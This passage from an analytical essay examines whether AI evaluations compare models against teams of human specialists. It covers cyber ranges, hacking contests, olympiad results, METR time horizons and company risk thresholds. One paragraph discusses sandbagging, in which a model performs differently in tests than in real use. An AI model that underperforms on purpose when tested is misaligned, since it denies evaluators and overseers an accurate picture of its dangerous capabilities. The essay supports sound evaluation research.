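Lin and colleagues highlight a cost of $18 an hour for ARTEMIS, against $60 for a professional on an average salary, but that configuration finished seventh. The configuration that finished second cost $59 an hour, almost the same as the professional, though much less than the $200 an hour the human participants actually received.

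They also acknowledge that the study was shorter than a typical penetration test, which usually lasts one to two weeks, and that the university's IT staff knew about it and let through activity they would normally have blocked. The models date from 2025, so newer ones would probably place higher. But testing newer models under the same conditions would not show how professionals would compare if they had two weeks and faced staff who were trying to stop them.

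### AI entrants in hacking contests

Contests seem to offer a large field of motivated human teams, which the ARTEMIS study lacked. Lin and colleagues cite two efforts from 2025 that entered AI agents in live competitions with people, one by Petrov and Volkov and the other by Anthropic. Petrov and Volkov also crowdsourced the elicitation, so the result depended less on one laboratory's skill at building agents.

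A human team in such a contest has to divide the challenges among its members, while a system can attempt all of them at once. Under a short deadline, part of the system's lead may therefore come from attempting more challenges, rather than from solving ones the people couldn't. An evaluator can check this by comparing which challenges each side solved. Lin and colleagues object that contests miss the main added risk from autonomous agents, which is that attackers can run many fast copies. A timed contest does reward speed, but only up to a limit. Once a system has solved every challenge, more copies add nothing to its score, whereas on a real network they would always have more to search.

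### The 20-hour estimate for a simulated attack

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests systems on cyber ranges, simulated networks in which an attacker must complete a long sequence of steps. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes a range that simulates a 32-step attack on a corporate network. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, in three of ten attempts, and it averaged 22 steps. Claude Opus 4.6, the next best, averaged 16. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model* reports that AISI later tested a newer version of Mythos Preview, which finished in six of ten attempts. If the two versions were equally capable, chance would produce a gap at least that large more than a third of the time.

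AISI estimates that the 32 steps would take humans 20 hours, but doesn't specify whether this means one expert's time or several people's combined hours. Because the estimate isn't based on human attempts, nobody knows what share of professionals would finish the range, or whether they would need 10 hours or 40. The figure is therefore only a rough description of the range's length, and there is no measured human performance to compare with that of a model that finishes it.

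Measuring the time would be affordable. If half of all attempts succeeded, three successes would take six attempts and about 120 hours, or $18,000 at $150 an hour. But the result would apply to an unusually easy target, because the range has no active defenders and no penalty for actions that would set off alarms. AISI therefore can't say whether Mythos Preview could attack a well-defended system.

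OpenAI's own cyber ranges have no human completion times. GPT-5.5 passed 14 of 15 scenarios, where a pass meant succeeding at least once in 16 attempts.

### No team of specialists with several days

None of these tests gave a team of specialists several days on a hazardous task. Cybench's times come from teams, and the longest is just over a day, but the tasks are self-contained contest puzzles. The professionals in ARTEMIS had access to a real network for four days, but each worked alone for about ten hours. The biology tests compare AI systems with individuals, or with a vote among individuals, and their longest stated time limit is three hours.

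Such a baseline may exist but be unpublished, because a government that had timed a team of specialists on a dangerous task would have good reasons to keep the details secret. When the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested GPT-5.5 with government partners, it examined whether the model could help biology experts in scenarios relevant to national security. OpenAI published only the conclusion, which compared GPT-5.5 with an earlier model and not with people.

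Three teams of four specialists, each working a 40-hour week on one task, would cost $72,000 at $150 an hour, so wages alone don't explain the gap. Vetting the participants and protecting what they produce would add to the cost, and a successful team would have created the plan the test was meant to guard against. Harmless substitute tasks avoid this last problem. Anthropic's 24-hour protein-design campaign, for example, has a fixed budget and a clear deliverable, and Anthropic could give it to a team of protein engineers on the same terms.

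## What a model that beats the baseline has shown

Suppose an evaluator paid several teams of specialists to spend a week on a harmless protein-design task, and an AI system outscored all of them. Readers could draw four conclusions of increasing strength, and each needs its own evidence.

| Claim | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| The system scored higher on these tasks | Comparable attempts, budgets and tools, with independent scoring |
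| It would beat such a team on similar tasks | New tasks from a defined field, several teams, and people who know the work |
| It could replace the team in real work | Trials on real projects, with unclear goals, colleagues and costly mistakes |
| It would let somebody do what used to require such a team | Trials with people like those in the threat model, including the physical steps |

### Scoring higher on the same tasks

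In July 2025 OpenAI and Google DeepMind announced that their systems had solved five of the six problems at that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for high-school students. Each scored 35 points out of 42, enough for a gold medal. The mathematician Terence Tao, a former gold medallist, pointed out at the time how much such a score depends on the format.

At the IMO, each country enters six students, who work alone with pen and paper and have four and a half hours a day for two days to solve three problems a day. Tao asked what would happen if the team leader changed those rules, and each change he described has a counterpart in AI testing. The blog post *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* (2025) reproduces his full list.

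| Tao's change to the olympiad | Counterpart in an AI test |
|---|---|
| Students get several days for each question | A larger budget of time or computing |
| The leader rewrites the questions in a more convenient form | People translate problems into a formal language |
| Students may use software, textbooks or the internet | Access to tools |
| All six students work on a problem together | Copies of a model share their progress |
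| The leader suggests approaches and steers students away from dead ends | Hints in the prompt, or human guidance |
| The leader submits the best of six solutions to each question | Best-of-k |
| The leader quietly withdraws a team that does badly | Developers announce only their successes |

Tao argued that students who don't always reach bronze under normal rules might reliably win gold under some of these. Suppose each student has a 40% chance of solving each problem, independently of the others. One student alone has a 4% chance of solving at least five of the six problems. If the leader can recognise and submit the best solution to each problem, the team has a 97% chance. Results also mislead when developers who fail withdraw quietly. If ten developers each have a 10% chance of gold and only winners announce their results, there is a 65% chance that the public hears about at least one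 gold medal.

Google DeepMind's 2024 entry had two of the advantages on Tao's list. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) reports that the entry scored 28 points, but that experts had to translate the problems into a formal language and the computation took days. The 2025 model worked in ordinary language within the students' time limit, so the seven-point rise in score understates the improvement.

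The 2025 conditions still differed from the students'. Google's model explored several solutions in parallel, and the company gave it worked solutions and general hints. OpenAI said its model followed the contestants' rules, and the company hired three former medallists to grade the proofs. In Scientific American's *AI Took on the Math Olympiad—But Mathematicians Aren’t Impressed*, the mathematician Emily Riehl compared best-of-k to several students working independently and handing in only their strongest answer. She also quoted the olympiad's president, who said the organisation could not validate the companies' methods, including how much computing power they used and whether humans were involved. Olympiad graders certified Google's proofs, so its score is reliable, but they did not certify how the model produced them.

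Elicitation also made a large difference. Riehl notes that the publicly available Gemini 2.5 Pro produced no completely correct solution in a separate test by MathArena. Other researchers reported solving five problems with the same model after adding general prompts and extra steps, though those steps may have given the model substantial help.

*Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* accepts Tao's objections but adds that almost all high-school students would still score zero under most of his relaxed rules. It considers parallel attempts fair because AI systems can also work in parallel in real use. That is a good reason to allow them, but a claim to have beaten people would still require pooling several students' answers too.

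A win over experts is also stronger evidence when it is scored independently. Margondai and colleagues point out that most prominent wins come from the companies that built the systems, and give those results less weight than the certified olympiad score.

### Beating such a team on similar tasks

Even a fair contest can use an unrepresentative set of problems. Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) uses difficulty ratings by Evan Chen, a coach of the US team. Chen rated five of the six 2025 problems medium or easier, and the other was one of three since 2000 that he rated "brutal". A system able to solve medium problems but not brutal ones would score 35 out of 42, so that score gives only a vague idea of how the system would do on a more typical set.

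Evaluators also favour tasks that a computer can score, and AI companies train their models extensively on such tasks. METR acknowledges that this makes it hard to build an automatically scored test that doesn't overestimate performance in real work.

Models may also have seen the answers. Witkin notes that METR itself reports public solutions for about 34% of HCAST tasks. He matched 35 groups of HCAST tasks to METR's time-horizon study and found that 11 had public solutions and another ten had public tasks without solutions. This doesn't prove that any model had memorised the solutions, but it weakens the evidence from those tasks. Margondai and colleagues cite more direct evidence for SWE-bench, from a study in which models that saw only a bug report located the faulty file far more often in the benchmark's projects than in others.

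The people in the baseline may also be unrepresentative. METR's maintainers were much faster than its contractors, so a system that beats a team of capable outsiders could still lose to a team that knows the project.

How far a result generalises also depends on which tasks count as similar. METR found roughly the same time horizons in mathematics as in software, but horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for operating a computer by looking at the screen. It estimates Claude 4.5 Sonnet's horizon for making coffee in the real world at about two minutes. These figures are for 2025 models, and newer ones may vary less across tasks, but a team baseline in one field still can't replace a baseline in another.

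### Replacing the team in real work

METR's researchers say their tasks are easier than real work in several ways. Hardly any tasks penalize a single mistake or require careful use of a limited resource, nothing changes unless the system changes it, and there is nobody to cooperate or compete with. The researchers also rated tasks for "messiness", and Witkin notes that no model in the original study succeeded on more than 30% of the messier half. Those models are now old, but newer systems could still be weaker on messy tasks than on tidy ones.

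Employers may also need much higher reliability than a benchmark measures. METR says some tasks are worth automating only if a system succeeds at least 98% of the time. According to Margondai and colleagues, Ord showed that METR's data fit a model in which a system is equally likely to fail at any point in a task. In this model, its chance of completing a task of length t is 2^(−t/h), where h is its 50% horizon. A system with a 16-hour horizon would reach 98% reliability only on tasks of up to 28 minutes. This figure is an extrapolation, because METR would need about 300 highly varied tasks in each range of lengths to measure reliability of 99%.

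Failures also take people's time. METR warns that a system with twice the horizon may need half as many interventions, but each one could take longer because the system fails in more complicated ways. Results from the versions of TasteVal without scores suggest that systems may also do worse without the quick feedback of a benchmark.

A team also coordinates with managers, clients and other teams. METR's suite has no tasks that require a system to work with a person over several rounds. METR therefore can't say whether a system with a three-year horizon could replace someone who gets regular feedback from a manager, or do the whole job alone.

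The most direct test would randomly assign similar real projects to human teams and to an AI system with a human manager. Clients could judge the results without knowing which side produced them, and the evaluator would count the cost of checking and rework.

Judging a system's professional ability by its contest results can also lead people to underestimate it. Riehl quotes the mathematician Kevin Buzzard, who says that when he arrived at Cambridge with an olympiad gold medal, he could not have helped any of the researchers there. AI systems moved much faster from olympiad problems to research problems. By October 2026, ProofCouncil had solved nine of the ten research problems in First Proof.

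### Helping somebody do what used to need a team

In *AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans*, Kulveit, Leech and colleagues (2026) argue that a test of dangerous capabilities is really a test of a person and an AI system working together, and that testing the system alone would greatly underestimate the risk. Testing the system alone can also overestimate the risk, if the person misunderstands good advice or can't carry it out. Margondai and colleagues report that people working with AI often do worse than the stronger of the two would alone, though most of those experiments used older and simpler systems than today's language models.

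Attacks with a physical component have further obstacles. A hypothetical project has three stages: making a plan, obtaining materials and doing the laboratory work.

| | Plan | Materials | Laboratory work | All three stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small group alone | 5% | 20% | 10% | 0.1% |
| Small group with an AI system that plans as well as specialists | 90% | 20% | 10% | 1.8% |
| Team of specialists | 90% | 80% | 70% | 50% |

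The system matches the specialists at planning and makes the small group 18 times more likely to succeed, but the group remains far less capable than the specialists. If the system could also teach laboratory skills, the group's chances would rise further. A written test covers only the planning stage, so an evaluator would have to measure the other stages separately, using harmless materials. Cyberattacks often have no physical stage, so a test on a realistic network comes much closer to the real harm.

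### Why losing to a team doesn't show safety

In the same example, suppose the system plans much worse than the specialists and raises the small group's chance of making a workable plan only from 5% to 30%. It would clearly lose to the specialists on a planning test, but it would still make the group six times as likely to succeed overall. When the threat model involves a weak actor, the important comparison is between that actor's chances with and without the system.

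An AI system with a low average success rate can also be dangerous when each attempt costs little. Suppose a team of hackers attacks one target a week and breaks into half of them, or 26 a year. An AI system succeeds against one target in 50, but its operator runs 10,000 copies against different targets and breaks into about 200. For a criminal who doesn't care which companies are hit, the system is far more useful than the team, although it would score far below the team in any head-to-head test.

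A model may also lose to the baseline because of weak elicitation or because of sandbagging, where it performs differently in a test than it would in real use. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's rules for severe risks, proposes using test methods that overcome sandbagging or assuming a cautious upper bound on what the model can do. If the baseline is a team, an evaluator who assumes an upper bound would compare it with the team's score.

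### The thresholds that companies use

AI companies set capability thresholds that trigger stronger safeguards. In its 2025 framework, OpenAI set two thresholds, "High" and "Critical", for biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. It requires safeguards before release for a model that reaches "High" and during development for one that reaches "Critical".

OpenAI's two biological thresholds, High and Critical, concern the person a model helps. A model reaches High if it gives novices (people with a basic technical background) meaningful help in creating known threats, compared with what they could do with the tools of 2021. It reaches Critical if it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if it can complete the whole engineering process without people. OpenAI compares models with experts on its biology tests, but the results are only indirect evidence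 of how much a novice would gain.

OpenAI defines its High and Critical levels in cybersecurity by what a system can do. High covers removing the bottlenecks that limit the scale of attacks, so a system can reach it even if it performs far worse than a human team on each attempt. Critical includes finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human intervention.

For self-improvement, OpenAI defines High as the equivalent of giving each of its researchers a very good mid-career research engineer as an assistant, relative to 2024. It defines Critical as either a superhuman research scientist or a sustained fivefold increase in the speed of progress. Its example is an improvement like that from o1 to o3 taking four weeks, which implies about 20 weeks at the 2024 pace.

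Anthropic has shifted its AI research threshold from individual expertise towards the pace of research. An earlier version of its policy, summarised in the forum post *Anthropic's updated Responsible Scaling Policy*, referred to complex AI research tasks "typically requiring human expertise". In an April update, Anthropic (2026) described the later threshold in terms of AI doubling the rate of progress. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists further changes to this threshold and to the one for novel biological and chemical weapons. According to UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold*, Anthropic called the research threshold "sharply accelerated AI-driven progress" in a stock-market filing. The company had not identified any current model that had passed the threshold but said one might reach it soon.

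Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework came closest to a team baseline. One threshold in its February 2025 version was the ability to fully automate the work of any team of Google researchers focused on improving AI, at a roughly comparable total cost.

| Threshold | Human comparator | Most relevant evidence |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, biology, High | Novice with 2021 tools | Novices with and without the model |
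| OpenAI, biology, Critical | Expert with the model's help, or none | Experts with and without the model, or completion of the whole process |
| OpenAI, cybersecurity, High and Critical | None | Success against realistic targets, with cost and scale |
| OpenAI, self-improvement, High | Mid-career research engineer | Researchers assisted by the model or by an engineer |
| OpenAI, self-improvement, Critical | Superhuman scientist, or the company's 2024 pace | Top researchers over weeks, or records of past progress |
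| Anthropic, AI research | The earlier pace of AI progress | Records of past progress |
| Google DeepMind, AI research (2025) | Any research team at Google | An interacting team with an equal budget |

Historical human baselines are hard to recreate. METR found that many developers no longer want to work without AI, so it would be difficult to recruit typical participants for an experiment that reproduces the conditions of 2024.

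Team baselines would also be useful to OpenAI before it sets any threshold. OpenAI closely tracks a risk only if, among other conditions, the actor could not already cause the same harm at the same scale and cost without advanced AI. Measuring what a small team can do with older tools and a fixed budget would test that condition directly.

In 2026 OpenAI made a major decision about a threshold whose definition didn't require a comparison with humans. *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that, based on internal evaluations and expert assessments, OpenAI could not rule out that Astra had reached Critical. By September OpenAI had concluded that Astra met the threshold, and it announced this in *Path to Astra*. A score against a hacking team could still have helped people understand the result.

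An evaluator also has a lot of freedom in how to test for a threshold. The forum post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* criticizes OpenAI for saying almost nothing in the framework about the evaluations themselves, which readers have to look for in the reports on individual models. The thresholds may also change. Constantin (2026) reported in August, in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, that a revision was under way.

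### The dispute over team baselines

The main argument for team baselines is that decision-makers can understand them. An official can picture what it means for a model to do better than four specialists who had a week and $25,000, but not what it means to score 0.79 on a benchmark. METR similarly defends time horizons as an intuitive way to compare AI systems with people.

OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, a proposal from late 2026, shows why such an anchor could matter. It calls for limits on how capable AI systems become relative to people, and suggests basing thresholds on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, alongside other evaluations. Any such limit would need some measurement of people, and a perplexity figure alone doesn't show how a system compares with a person or a team. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την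 υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), citing TechCrunch, reports that OpenAI's chief scientist acknowledged that perplexity figures are hard to compare between companies and miss gains from step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders also can't verify OpenAI's figures.

Critics object that team baselines cost too much and quickly go out of date. Margondai and colleagues find that where systems have overtaken experts, they typically went from well below expert level to at least matching it within one or two years. A team baseline that takes six months to organise might therefore be useful for only a year or so.

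Supporters can reply that trials of how much AI helps people often cost more. Suppose an evaluator expects a model to raise novices' success rate from 10% to 30%. By the standard formula, the trial needs about 59 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If all 118 work a 40-hour week at $50 an hour, wages come to $236,000, compared with $72,000 for three teams of four specialists working the same hours at $150 an hour. The evaluator would also have to repeat the trial, or at least the half with AI, for each new model, but could reuse the teams' scores for as long as the tasks stay secret and difficult.

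A more serious objection is that these baselines measure the wrong thing. Kulveit and colleagues want evaluators to measure how much more a person or team can achieve with AI, instead of whether AI can do the work alone. They cite research in which making a system more accurate on its own sometimes made it less useful in combination with a person. The objection is largely right for misuse by novices, because comparing a model with specialists cannot measure how much a novice gains from using it.

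Kulveit and colleagues still propose using cheap tests of AI systems on their own for screening, followed by simulated people for intermediate work and trials with real participants for systems close to release. A team baseline could help with the screening. A system that performs far below specialists on planning may need a smaller trial than one that beats them, although it might still help novices.

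Other critics would judge systems by absolute outcomes, such as whether an attack works. This is better when the outcome is clearly harmful and evaluators can test it safely, but it is less informative when they have to use a substitute. If a system breaks into a simulated network, officials still need to know whether an ordinary criminal could have done the same in an afternoon or a skilled team would have needed several weeks.

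Witkin argues that bad human data can be worse than none, and that METR's baselines are so flawed that people should discard its time-horizon graph. One reader replied that the graph clearly contains some information and that Witkin should make specific predictions about where it will mislead. METR defends the trend by arguing that its tasks differ in length by a factor of about 10,000, so even large errors in the human times would have a modest effect on the doubling time.

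Witkin answers that the errors may be larger for long tasks, which specialists might finish much faster than METR's contractors did. Suppose the human times are correct for the shortest tasks but ten times too long for the longest, with the error growing steadily in between. The true range would then be a factor of 1,000, or about 10 doublings instead of 13, and a doubling time of seven months would become about nine. The trend would remain, but a reported horizon of 16 hours could really be a few hours. Witkin's criticism is therefore strongest when someone uses a human baseline to decide whether a system has crossed a threshold.
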